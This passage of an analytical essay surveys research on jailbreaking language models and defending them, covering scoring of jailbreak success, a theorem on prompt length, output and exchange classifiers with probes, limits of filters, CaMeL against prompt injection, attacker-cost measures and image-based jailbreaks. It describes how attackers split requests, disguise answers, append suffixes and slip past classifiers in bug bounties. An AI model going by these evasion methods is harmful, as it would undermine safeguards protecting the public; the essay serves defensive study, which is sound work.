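Early jailbreak research often skipped this check and counted any reply that wasn't a refusal. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, give the example of a paper that claimed a 43% success rate against GPT-4 just from translating requests into Scots Gaelic. When they tried to reproduce the result, the replies were mostly vacuous or incoherent. They proposed scoring each reply as

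score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2,

where "refused" is 0 or 1 and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. If the assistant answers, "The killer is the last person you would suspect," it hasn't refused, but the reply is so unspecific that it should score low.

To check the formula, Souly and colleagues had five people rate 1,361 replies on a scale from 0 to 1. A program that only looked for refusal phrases rated the replies 0.48 too high on average, while the formula rated them 0.01 too high. They then used the formula to test 37 jailbreaks. On GPT-4o, only two methods averaged above 0.5, but an attacker who picked the best method for each request would have averaged 0.95, so the low averages understate the risk.

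The usefulness requirement could restore a sort of bound if attacks that stray further from the plain request also make the answer worse. Souly and colleagues found signs of this. They tested jailbreaks on Dolphin, a model trained to drop its safety behavior, and on GPT-4o with harmless exam questions. Neither test involved refusals, so any drop in quality had to come from the jailbreak. The jailbreaks that best prevented refusals tended to produce worse answers.

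Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured the loss more strictly. They made models refuse math and biology questions with known answers, jailbroke the models, and checked whether the answers were right. They define

jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) / normal accuracy,

and count only the questions that the jailbroken model answers. Llama 3.1 70B normally solves 93.9% of a set of school math problems. PAIR's tax on these was as high as 91%, which means an accuracy of about 8%. Many-shot jailbreaking, which puts a long series of example dialogues before the question, cost very little. The largest losses came from methods that rework the request heavily, even though Nikolić and colleagues had told PAIR to change only the context and leave the question itself alone.

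Souly and colleagues, by contrast, found PAIR to be among the most effective methods. The two results are compatible, because the StrongREJECT score measures how specific and convincing an answer is, and a wrong answer can be both. The tasks also differed, since a person can write a decent reply to a StrongREJECT request after an hour on the internet, while a single mistake in a math problem makes the answer wrong.

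Newer models seem to lose much less accuracy when jailbroken. Zhu and colleagues tested their 28 jailbreaks on five sets of science questions and tried ten ways of phrasing each question, keeping the best result. On average, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its normal accuracy, but the much stronger Opus 4.6, at maximum thinking effort, lost only 7.7%. Jailbreaks that added more tokens tended to reduce accuracy more (the rank correlation was 0.69, where 1 would be a perfect match). That relationship is roughly what a natural bound would look like, but the bound gets looser as models improve, and the prefixes from Boundary Point Jailbreaking reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only 2%.

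I would not extend this result to free-form rewriting yet.

All 28 jailbreaks are fixed templates, some combined with a cipher, and none uses a language model to reword the request as PAIR does. Nikolić and colleagues tested methods that do, and found that the jailbreak tax was about as high for the largest Llama 3.1 model as for the smallest. Jailbreaks may also reduce performance more on longer tasks. In a preliminary test in which a version of Opus 4.6 worked as an agent, some of the jailbreaks reduced its performance by 40% on average.

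### A theorem about prompt length

*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under certain assumptions, a long enough prompt can bring out any bad behavior that training has made rare but hasn't eliminated.

They describe the model's output as a mixture of two sources of text,

P = α P₋ + (1 − α) P₊,

where P₋ is badly behaved, P₊ is well behaved, and α is the weight of P₋ before anyone has typed a prompt. Each sentence gets a behavior score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). The theorem needs three assumptions:

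- α is above zero, though it may be tiny.
- The average score of P₋ is at most some negative number γ, whatever the prompt.
- P₋ and P₊ remain distinguishable. However much text P₋ has already produced, its next sentence is more probable under P₋ than under P₊, and the logarithm of that ratio averages more than some positive number β.

A prompt then works like evidence about which source is writing. After the model has read it, the odds of P₋ against P₊ are

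α / (1 − α) × P₋(prompt) / P₊(prompt).

Suppose α is one in 485 million and β is 5. A typical sentence in the style of P₋ multiplies the odds of bad behavior by e⁵, or about 148. After four such sentences the odds are even, and after five they are about 148 to 1. These values of α and β are within the ranges that Wolf and colleagues estimated for Llama models.

The theorem states that for any small margin ε, some prompt with a length of

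(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

sentences pushes the model's average score below γ + ε. In the example, with ε = 0.1, that comes to 4.7, so five sentences are enough. Because the length depends on the logarithm of α, training that makes the bad behavior a thousand times rarer adds only about 1.4 sentences.

Wolf and colleagues say that, within the limits of their framework, the result applies to any behavior that a model has some probability of showing. Those limits matter because, although a language model gives at least a tiny probability to almost any text, it doesn't necessarily contain a source that behaves badly after every possible prompt. The researchers couldn't extract such a source from a real model, so they trained a copy of Llama 2 13B to behave badly and used its sentences as prompts for the original. The original's behavior deteriorated after about three sentences, close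 to what the theory predicted.

That is decent evidence for the mechanism, but the tested behaviors were traits and opinions, such as disagreeableness and hostility to immigration, and none involved forbidden information. The theorem also applies only to the next sentence, so it doesn't guarantee a long or useful answer. It covers the model alone, without any safety filter.

If the system limits prompts to less than the length in the formula, the theorem no longer guarantees that an attack exists. Wolf and colleagues suggest that short limits could in theory protect a model, and such a limit would be a bound that needs no starting prompt. But the formula only gives a length that is sufficient for an attack. Shorter attacks may exist, so a limit wouldn't prove the model safe. For Llama 2, the limit would also have to be around three sentences, which is too short for many ordinary uses.

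Limiting the length of each message wouldn't be enough either. Under some further assumptions, Wolf and colleagues prove that a user can spread the attack over a conversation. The user then needs more text in total, because each well-behaved reply from the model shifts the odds back toward P₊.

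## The case for securing outputs and raising the attacker's cost

The theorem on prompt length covers a language model on its own, but developers can add other defenses around it. OpenAI, for example, combines trained refusals with classifiers and offline detection of abuse. Some researchers think defenses like these make the distance between two prompts largely irrelevant. On this view, developers should control what the system can output, or make attacks require so many resources that few people will succeed.

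### One rule for every context

Rando and colleagues report an argument that jailbreaks may be easier to prevent than attacks on images. An image classifier has to recognize guacamole without ever giving that label to a cat. The cinema's assistant never has a good reason to reveal the ending, so it can decline to answer whenever an answer might reveal it.

Rando and colleagues reply that people can express the same knowledge in many ways, and that an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions. They cite *Breach by a Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024), which studies attackers who piece together forbidden information from individually acceptable answers. Suppose the film has eight suspects, and the customer asks who attends the funeral, who owns a car and who was abroad in May. If each answer rules out half of the remaining suspects, the customer can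 identify the killer after three answers without the assistant ever naming the killer.

The cinema could refuse all questions about the plot and lose little, but a developer worried about chemical weapons can't refuse all questions about chemistry, because students and doctors ask many of the same things. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that limiting what an attacker can infer also limits what honest users can learn.

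This objection defeats the claim that preventing jailbreaks is simple. It is weaker against a narrower goal, because the attacker has to know which questions to ask and how the answers fit together. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) set the narrower goal of stopping universal jailbreaks, which are strategies that get detailed answers to the vast majority of forbidden questions in a subject. They reason that someone without expertise needs reliable help with many steps in a row. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, and the steps are independent, the chance of succeeding at ten in a row is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. Real steps are not independent, and an attacker may already know how to do some of them, so Sharma and colleagues offer this model only as an illustration.

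### How an output classifier works

Their system uses an input classifier, which reads the prompt, and an output classifier, which reads the answer as the model writes it. After every token, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system cuts the answer off.

A useful answer to either the plain request or the diary request has to identify the killer. If a classifier's only input is the answer, rewording the question doesn't help the customer unless it also changes the answer.

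The classifier has to decide early, even though the label in its training data applies to a whole answer. Sharma and colleagues therefore train it on every partial answer, from the first token to the last, and penalize it each time its estimate differs from the final label. The estimate they use is

(1 − ω) × current score + ω × highest score so far,

where ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training. The highest score matters because the system can't undo a decision to stop.

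The training examples come from a "constitution," a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For chemical weapons, the list permits explanations of high-school chemistry and forbids help with obtaining restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training writes questions and answers for each category. The researchers then multiply these examples by translating and paraphrasing them and adding known jailbreaks, so the classifiers learn from many wordings of the same content.

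To test a prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 actively took part. They knew the system's architecture and tried to make it answer ten forbidden questions. Sharma and colleagues estimate that they spent 4,720 hours on the attacks (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions, and nine reports succeeded on more than six. When an answer had to match the full detail, no report succeeded on more than five.

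The best reports mostly exploited the grading. Some attackers reworded their requests to ask for something more innocent, and others obtained very long answers that scored points through volume. Rewording helped, but it also made the answers less harmful, as one would expect if the classifiers were working. One report looked like a universal jailbreak until the researchers found a programming error that had let up to 128 tokens through after the output classifier flagged the answer.

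Much of the protection may come from the input classifier. A sample of the attackers' prompts succeeded 14% of the time against a model with ordinary safety training. Adding the input classifier cut this to 2%, and also adding the output classifier cut it to 0.5%. Sharma and colleagues don't report a figure for the output classifier alone, so these results don't show how well a defense would work if it ignored the prompt.

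The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which is too much for a usable product. A later version, which covered only chemical weapons, raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and compute use by 23.7%. It blocked more than 95% of a large set of automatically generated jailbreaks, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. But Sharma and colleagues tested this version only with automated attacks, so the thousands of hours people spent trying to break the system are evidence only for the prototype.

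### Reading the answer together with the question

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that attackers could get past the 2025 design by scattering a request through a longer text or by having the model disguise its answer. Suppose a customer's message assigns a color to each character in the film. The answer "blue" then identifies the killer, but a classifier that reads only the answer can't detect that. Whether an output is harmful can depend on the prompt, so a defender can't ignore prompts altogether.

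These disguises also carry a jailbreak tax. Two attacks of this general kind reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a test of difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%, relative losses of 56% and 34%. Cunningham and colleagues find the difference between the two worrying because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy even less.

Their solution is an "exchange classifier," which reads the answer together with the prompt. It needed 50% more computing power than the older pair of classifiers, so they then looked for savings. In a two-stage version, a small classifier reads everything and passes about 10% of traffic to a larger one. The final version replaces the small classifier with a linear probe, which reuses numbers that the protected model has already computed. If a is the list of the model's internal values at the current token, the probe's score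 is

σ(w · a + b),

where training sets the weights w and the constant b, and σ converts the result to a probability. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion. Only about 5.5% of real traffic had a high enough score to go on to the separate classifier. For those exchanges, the system combines the two raw scores, giving the probe a weight of 0.55 and the classifier 0.45.

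The table compares the four versions. An attack counts as a serious vulnerability if it gets the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Computing cost, relative to the first system | Serious vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
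| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final version with probe | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The new design uses much less compute, but it reduces refusals by less than it first appears. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% reported in 2025. Their own implementation of the older design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, so the new design accounts for little of the drop.

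Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version. They found only one serious vulnerability, after 30 hours, and no attack that got answers to all eight questions. That is a good result, but the counts are too small to show clearly that the final version is more robust than the first. If both were equally weak, 198,000 queries would reveal 3.7 serious vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. Experts outside the bounty program did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

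### Limits on what a filter can detect

Better training can't fix every weakness of a filter. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that there can be language models that no efficient prompt filter can protect. For such a model, an attacker can easily write harmful prompts that the filter can't distinguish from harmless ones.

The argument assumes that the filter has less computing time than the model it protects. A time-lock puzzle hides a message until someone has done a set amount of computation, which extra processors don't speed up much. If a request is inside such a puzzle, the model has time to open it but the filter doesn't. Refusing every such message would also block harmless messages that look the same. Ball and colleagues also describe a setting in which filtering the output is computationally infeasible.

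These results rest on cryptographic assumptions, for instance that time-lock puzzles are as hard to open as cryptographers believe. They show that vulnerable models can exist, but not that any particular product is vulnerable or that a real chatbot could solve the puzzle and then answer well.

Companies want filters to be cheap, so they give them less computing power than the models they protect. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, has seen a version of this problem in practice. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that a more capable model can be easier to attack if it understands a language or encoding that a weaker monitoring model does not. A filter as powerful as the model would avoid this but would roughly double the cost of each answer.

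Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside the model can't make it safe. Anthropic's probe is partly an exception, since it reads the model's internal values. If the model has decoded a disguised message, those values may reflect its meaning. This is a reason to expect probes to help, but nobody has proved that they catch every such message.

### Systems that lack the means

A cinema could also withhold the ending from its assistant. Then no wording would extract it, and the cinema wouldn't need a filter. Two lines of research seek similar protection for more useful systems.

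In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads while working for someone else. Suppose the cinema's manager asks an assistant to summarize customer e-mails, and one e-mail contains an instruction to forward the staff's private messages. In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) propose a system called CaMeL that separates the manager's instructions from the e-mails.

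CaMeL uses two language models. The first sees only the manager's request and writes a short program to carry it out. The second reads the e-mails and extracts information from them, but it can't send messages or use any other tool. Conventional software runs the program, tracks where each piece of information came from, and checks every action against written rules. The hostile e-mail can't add a step to the program, however it is worded. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with this guarantee, while an undefended system completed 84%.

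The guarantee doesn't cover jailbreaks, because CaMeL trusts the user, and in a jailbreak the user is the attacker. It also doesn't ensure that the extracted information is true. A hostile e-mail could still cause a misleading summary, even if it couldn't get the assistant to forward anything. The guarantee also depends on someone writing rules that forbid the right actions.

Removing dangerous material from training data comes closer to producing a model that can't reveal dangerous knowledge because it doesn't have it. Rando and colleagues state that if a model lacks the knowledge for a dangerous task, attacks on it will never succeed. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by filtering out text related to biological threats and training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the remaining data. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further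 training on 300 million tokens of such text, with no observed loss of unrelated abilities. This is a much harsher test than a jailbreak because the attacker can change the model itself.

The filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone put it in the prompt, so the protection weakens if a model can search the web. A more capable model might also work out some of the missing facts from general science. Data filtering suits only harms that depend on specialized knowledge, and a model needs no rare facts to write a threatening letter. A developer also can't remove everything about computer security from a model that is supposed to write secure code. UK AISI calls the evidence for data filtering early and says it is still unclear how precise and effective it can be.

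CaMeL's protection can be proved if the software and the rules are correct. Data filtering can't provide this guarantee, because the filter may miss some documents and nobody can list everything a model might infer from the rest.

### Cost in place of a radius

If developers can't rule out every attack, they can still try to make attacks harder. Image researchers report accuracy at a given perturbation radius. For jailbreaks, the closest equivalent is the effort an attacker needs to find a universal jailbreak.

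UK AISI measures an attacker's effort in hours of expert work. It tested two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests related to biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness in the first, while experts needed more than seven hours to develop a new attack on the second, a difference UK AISI puts at about 40 times. It has still found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, experts found one for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber query the company provided.

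The figure depends heavily on the subject. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a UK AISI researcher, gives five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. If a developer advertises only the first figure, customers learn little about how well its defenses protect against other harmful content. More capable models are also not reliably harder to attack. UK AISI found almost no correlation between models' scores on a science test and their resistance to attacks (R² = 0.097, where 1 would be a perfect fit), and thinks robustness depends mostly on how much effort companies put into defenses.

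Expert hours are also an imperfect measure of the time a real attacker would spend. In its work with OpenAI, UK AISI had access to unreleased prototypes and to the reasoning of the company's safety monitors, and could test with some protections switched off. An outsider would probably need longer, but one who copies a published jailbreak needs almost no time. Even seven hours is short compared with the time it takes to build a weapon. The time matters more if the developer notices the attempts and bans the account than if the attacker can practice undisturbed.

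FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, estimates the attacker's cost in dollars. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it split known jailbreaks into their building blocks, recombined them automatically and ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models. An attack counted as universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. Finding one that worked in every subject cost $58 for Grok 4.5, and finding one for cyberattacks alone cost $24. Finding a universal jailbreak for Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that an attacker using its tools would need to spend more than $14,000 to find one.

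OpenAI reports robustness as a curve. In one test for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), automated attackers hold conversations with the model and adjust their approach to its answers. For a budget of n attempts, the model succeeds only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. If each attempt had an independent chance p of success, the model's chance of surviving all of them would be

(1 − p)ⁿ.

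With p = 8.5%, the model would withstand 10 attempts about 41% of the time and 50 attempts about 1% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, since attackers learn from failures and some requests are harder than others. The budget n still works somewhat like the radius ε, because a larger value gives the attacker more freedom, so the model's rate of resisting attacks can only stay the same or fall. This test covers the model alone, without the classifiers that OpenAI uses in its products.

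Unlike a certificate, an estimate of the attacker's cost guarantees nothing about untried attacks. If an expert finds a jailbreak in seven hours, a faster attack may still take only five minutes. If a search finds nothing, we know only that this search failed. FAR.AI's figure of $14,000 applies only to attackers who use FAR.AI's tools, so it isn't a minimum price for every attacker, and the organization itself says that the result is "not a certificate of safety."

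OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks in the GPT-5.6 models, and FAR.AI's toolkit found none in GPT-5.6 Sol. Yet AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* reports that a universal jailbreak got Sol to assist with cyberattacks.

New methods can also suddenly change how much effort an attack takes. In February 2026, UK AISI introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the automated prefix search described above, which produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Estimates of expert hours made before then are a poor guide to the effort required of an attacker who can automate the work.

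Making attacks harder can be useful even if the defense doesn't last. UK AISI reasonably argues that strong defenses on the most capable models delay the point at which dangerous abilities become cheap and widely available, giving governments and companies time to prepare. However, Rando and colleagues warn that layered defenses are hard for outsiders to test rigorously because they are complex and partly secret. UK AISI could examine OpenAI's safeguards only because the company gave it access, which most researchers who might want to check an estimate of the effort an attack takes don't have.

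## Whether adding or swapping tokens is a small change

An attacker who stays inside a norm ball changes a picture only slightly. A token-edit attack on text also starts from a given input and has a fixed limit on edits, but whether that limit keeps the change small depends on how many tokens the attacker may choose and what those tokens can mean.

### Counting the edits

Suppose the cinema's assistant has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. An attacker who swaps exactly two of the 14 tokens in the plain request can pick the positions in 91 ways and put any of 31,999 other tokens in each, which gives

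91 × 31,999² ≈ 9 × 10¹⁰

messages. A computer that checked a million of them per second would finish in about 26 hours. An attacker who leaves the request alone and adds 20 tokens has

32,000²⁰ ≈ 10⁹⁰

options, far too many for any computer to check.

A large number of options doesn't make the change large. In the usual ball for a CIFAR-10 picture, each of the 3,072 color values can take up to 17 levels (the original, eight steps up and eight steps down), so the ball contains up to 17³⁰⁷², or about 10³⁷⁸⁰, pictures. That is far more than the number of suffixes, but a person would give almost all of the pictures the original label.

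Suffixes are different because 20 tokens can say almost anything. Most of the 10⁹⁰ are gibberish, but every English sentence of 20 tokens is among them. So is this continuation of the film request:

"because I am writing a review for my local newspaper and need to be certain that I describe it correctly"

The result is a token-edit attack because it keeps the request and adds 20 tokens. It is also free-form rewriting, since it reframes the request in ordinary language to try to persuade the assistant. Some real attacks also fit both descriptions, such as AutoDAN, which puts fluent text before the request. Rando and colleagues suggest a fixed-length prefix as a bounded problem, but that prefix could also contain such text.

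Other rewritings fall outside both budgets. A customer could ask:

"What happens in the last scene and which of the suspects committed the murder"

This also has 14 words, but it differs from the plain request at 11 positions, so a limit of two swaps excludes it. It doesn't begin with the plain request, so it isn't a suffix attack. The 20 meaningless tokens are a suffix attack but not a rewriting. The two kinds of attack overlap, but neither contains the other.

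An image classifier that withstood every unrestricted attack would also withstand the norm-bounded ones, which are a subset of them. Token edits can produce gibberish, so they are not a subset of fluent rewritings, and an assistant that withstood every fluent rewriting might still fail against them.

### A suffix as a patch

In attacks on image classifiers, a sticker added to the scene resembles a suffix more closely than faint noise does. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) designed a sticker that makes a classifier ignore everything else in the picture. They optimized it over many pictures, positions, sizes and angles so that it would work almost anywhere. A standard classifier identified a banana on a table with 97% confidence. When they put the sticker on the table, the classifier identified a toaster with 99% confidence.

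Like a GCG suffix, the sticker is easy to notice but still works. Brown and colleagues warned that defenses against small changes might not stop a large, local one.

Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *CertMask*, write a patched picture as

x′ = r ⊙ z + (1 − r) ⊙ x,

where x is the original, z is the attacker's content, r is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. Inside the patch, the attacker may choose any colors at all. Outside it, nothing changes. The limit applies to the size of the region and not to how far any color value may move.

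A suffix works in much the same way. The attacker can choose every token in one block freely but can't change the rest. A single GCG suffix can also work for many requests, just as a single sticker works in many scenes. Kumar and colleagues distinguish three versions of the text attack: a block at the end, a block anywhere in the message, and tokens scattered throughout it. The second is the closest to a patch in an unknown position, while the third is more like an ℓ0 attack on scattered pixels. They knew of no attack that scattered its tokens when they wrote.

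The comparison is useful to defenders because they can remove a patch by covering it up. Suppose a picture is 224 pixels square and the patch is 32 pixels square, about 2% of the area. A mask 64 pixels square hides the whole patch if the patch's center lies within the middle 32 pixels of the mask in both directions. A grid of 49 masks, seven across and seven down, therefore covers every position the patch could take. If the defender applies each mask to a separate copy of the picture, at least one copy contains none of the patch. Lyu and colleagues add more masks so that several copies are clean, then derive a certificate by comparing the classifier's answers. The text counterpart is deleting tokens, as Kumar and colleagues do.

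Certificates against patches can be fairly strong. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) reports that PatchCleanser, a masking defense, has a certified accuracy of 62.1% on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, against a square patch covering 2% of the picture. The certified accuracy of 41.78% mentioned above for ℓ∞ changes was on CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes. The datasets and attacks differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that an obvious change to one part of a picture can be easier to defend against than an invisible change to all of it.

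Masking works only if the classifier can recognize what remains. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) reports that PatchCleanser could certify 1.7% and 4.8% of traffic-sign pictures with two ordinary networks, which misclassified partly hidden signs. Training the networks on masked pictures raised these figures to 53.5% and 60.0%. A text filter that deletes tokens also depends on recognizing a forbidden request from its remaining words.

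The comparison is imperfect, though, because the patches in these tests cover about 2% of a picture, whereas 20 tokens added to the film request make up 59% of the message. Unlike a patch, which hides whatever is underneath it, a suffix leaves every word of the request in place. A few added words can also easily change what a message asks for, whereas a small sticker seldom changes what a photograph shows.

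### Small changes that alter the correct label

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues looked for small changes that alter an input's correct label but not the classifier's answer, the reverse of a norm-bounded attack. In one example, changing 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5, but a classifier trained to ignore small changes still answers "3."

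Researchers altered images of digits automatically and by hand, then asked 40 people to label them. An altered digit counted as a success if at least 70% of the people who saw it gave it the same new label. An automated ℓ0 attack succeeded on 55 of 100 digits, changing an average of about 26 pixels in those 55.

Tramèr and colleagues also tested a network with a proved accuracy of at least 87% for ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.4. On 100 digits altered automatically within that limit, the network gave the original label 96% of the time, but its labels matched people's on only 63%. On 50 digits that one researcher altered by hand, its labels matched people's on 12%. The proof was still correct, because it guaranteed only that the network would keep the original label. The limit was larger than the customary 0.3, but even at 0.3 the automated attack changed people's answers for 21 of 100 digits.

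Training against small changes made this problem worse. On the digits from the successful ℓ0 attacks, an undefended network's labels matched people's labels 80% of the time, while the labels from a network designed to resist ℓ0 changes matched only 38%.

It is easy to produce the same effect in text:

| Message | Change to the plain request | Does it ask for the ending? |
|---|---|---|
| "Tell me how the movie ends and who turns out to be the murderer" | 2 swaps | yes |
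| "Tell me how the film begins and who turns out to be the director" | 2 swaps | no |
| the plain request, then "Do not answer this" | 4 added tokens | no, if taken at its word |
| the plain request, then the line about a newspaper review | 20 added tokens | yes |
| "What happens in the last scene and which of the suspects committed the murder" | 11 positions differ | yes |
| "Write the diary entry in which the detective names the person she has arrested" | 14 positions differ | yes |

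Part of the problem is specific to Hamming distance. "Please tell me how the film ends and who turns out to be killer" inserts one word into the plain request and drops another. This shifts everything in between by one place, so the two requests differ at 13 positions. Edit distance, which also counts insertions and deletions, gives a more sensible 2. But the edit distance to the diary request is still 14, and to the harmless question about the director it is still 2.

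Tramèr and colleagues prove that no simple replacement will fix this. A distance that tracked meaning perfectly would always place inputs with the same label closer together than inputs with different labels. If the cinema had such a distance, along with one example message that asks for the ending and one that doesn't, it could classify every new message correctly by checking which example is closer. Finding a perfect distance is therefore as hard as building a perfect filter. An imperfect distance can still be useful, but its errors will affect any radius based on it.

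Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, apply a similar idea to harmful requests. If K is the smallest number of tokens whose information has to go before a request stops being harmful, then the largest radius R within which every message keeps its harmful meaning satisfies

R ≤ K − 1.

Two swaps are enough to make the film request harmless, so its R is at most 1. Chen and colleagues estimated K for 50 harmful requests and got an average limit of 2.12 tokens. They made only one estimate per request and nobody else checked them, so the exact figure is uncertain, but it is far below the 20 tokens that suffix attacks usually add. One of their certified filters had an average radius of 2.76, which suggests that it would still flag some requests that were no longer harmful.

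They also note that a 20-token suffix can turn a harmful request into a harmless one, for instance by telling the model to refuse and explain the danger. They therefore doubt results in which randomized defenses withstand more than 60% of attacks with suffixes of that length. They think suffixes that flip the filter's decision must exist and that the attacks failed to find them. But if people would also call the new message harmless, the filter is right to let it through, so a low score in such a test would not necessarily mean the filter was bad.

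Attackers have little use for edits that remove the harmful meaning, so a filter that still blocks the edited messages mainly harms honest users. A filter that had to flag every message within two swaps of the plain request would also block the question about the director. Blocking a request that ends in "Do not answer this" would do much less harm, since hardly anyone would send it.

### Word swaps that people reject

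Researchers attacking text classifiers faced this problem before jailbreaks became common. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) examined TextFooler and GeneticAttack, two attacks that replace words with supposed synonyms until a classifier changes its answer. They asked people to rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) whether the altered text kept its meaning. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70, both below the minimum of 4 that Morris and colleagues proposed.

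In one film review, TextFooler replaced "riveting" with "baffling" and "romantic ride" with "sappy motorbike." The classifier's label changed from positive to negative, which counted as a successful attack, although a person might well have labeled the edited review negative too.

Morris and colleagues then required closer synonyms and added a grammar check. TextFooler's success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%, so most of its apparent success had depended on changes that people would reject. Some of the remaining attacks were small. Changing "film" to "films" in a review that advised readers to skip the film made one classifier label the review positive.

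People also struggle to fool a classifier by swapping words while preserving a text's sentiment. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), participants swapped words by hand while seeing how the classifier responded. They fooled it about half the time, but other readers judged that only 58% of the texts that fooled it kept their original sentiment.

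These studies used older classifiers, so their success rates are weak evidence about current language models. The finding about meaning is more likely to still hold, because it comes from human readers. Limiting the number of swapped words doesn't ensure that the correct label stays the same, so researchers still have to check whether it has changed.

### Pixel limits on models that read images

The norm ball applies literally to one kind of jailbreak. Vision-language models accept pictures along with text, so an attacker can type a forbidden request and attach a slightly altered picture. In *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023) tried this on MiniGPT-4, an early open model, using a picture of a panda. They altered the picture to make the model more likely to produce 66 hateful sentences, then paired the altered picture with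 40 separate harmful instructions. The table shows how often the model complied.

| What accompanied the instruction | Identity attacks | Disinformation | Violence and crime | Hostility to humanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| unaltered picture | 26.2% | 48.9% | 50.1% | 20.0% |
| picture altered by up to 16/255 | 61.5% | 58.9% | 80.0% | 50.0% |
| picture altered by up to 32/255 | 70.0% | 74.4% | 87.3% | 73.3% |
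| picture altered by up to 64/255 | 77.7% | 84.4% | 81.3% | 53.3% |
| picture with no limit | 78.5% | 91.1% | 84.0% | 63.3% |
| 32 freely chosen text tokens | 58.5% | 68.9% | 24.0% | 26.7% |

Even under the tightest pixel limit, the image attack was more effective than an attack with 32 freely chosen tokens in three of the four categories, and the token search took about 12 times as much computation. Pixels are easier to optimize because an attacker can adjust them gradually, whereas a token can only be replaced with a different one. Qi and colleagues thought better search methods might narrow the gap.

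A higher limit can't weaken the best possible attack, but the measured rates drop in two categories when the limit rises from 32/255 to 64/255. The rates also depend on the search and on chance, because Qi and colleagues optimized the pictures for a different set of sentences and tested only 40 instructions.

The ball also has a different purpose here. It keeps the picture looking like a panda, but the attacker's forbidden request isn't about the panda and arrives as text with no limit on it. Qi and colleagues say the changes needn't be imperceptible. A pixel limit would matter more if the attacker had to get the picture past a person, for instance by e-mailing it to the cinema's manager, who then shows it to the assistant.

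For several years it was unclear how much such attacks threatened commercial models. Attackers usually can't see these models' internals, so they have to create the picture on an open model and hope that it also works on the target. Qi and colleagues had some success with this on three models, but *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports that it rarely worked in a study of more than 40. The exceptions were mostly between closely related models, such as two versions of a model with different amounts of training. One possible explanation is that pixels offer so much freedom that the search finds a pattern that works only on the model used to create the picture.

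A newer method seems to support that explanation. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) restricts the image patterns the search may use, but rewards any output with the right meaning rather than requiring exact words. It reports strong transfer across models, so the tighter limit on the image apparently made the attack more dangerous.

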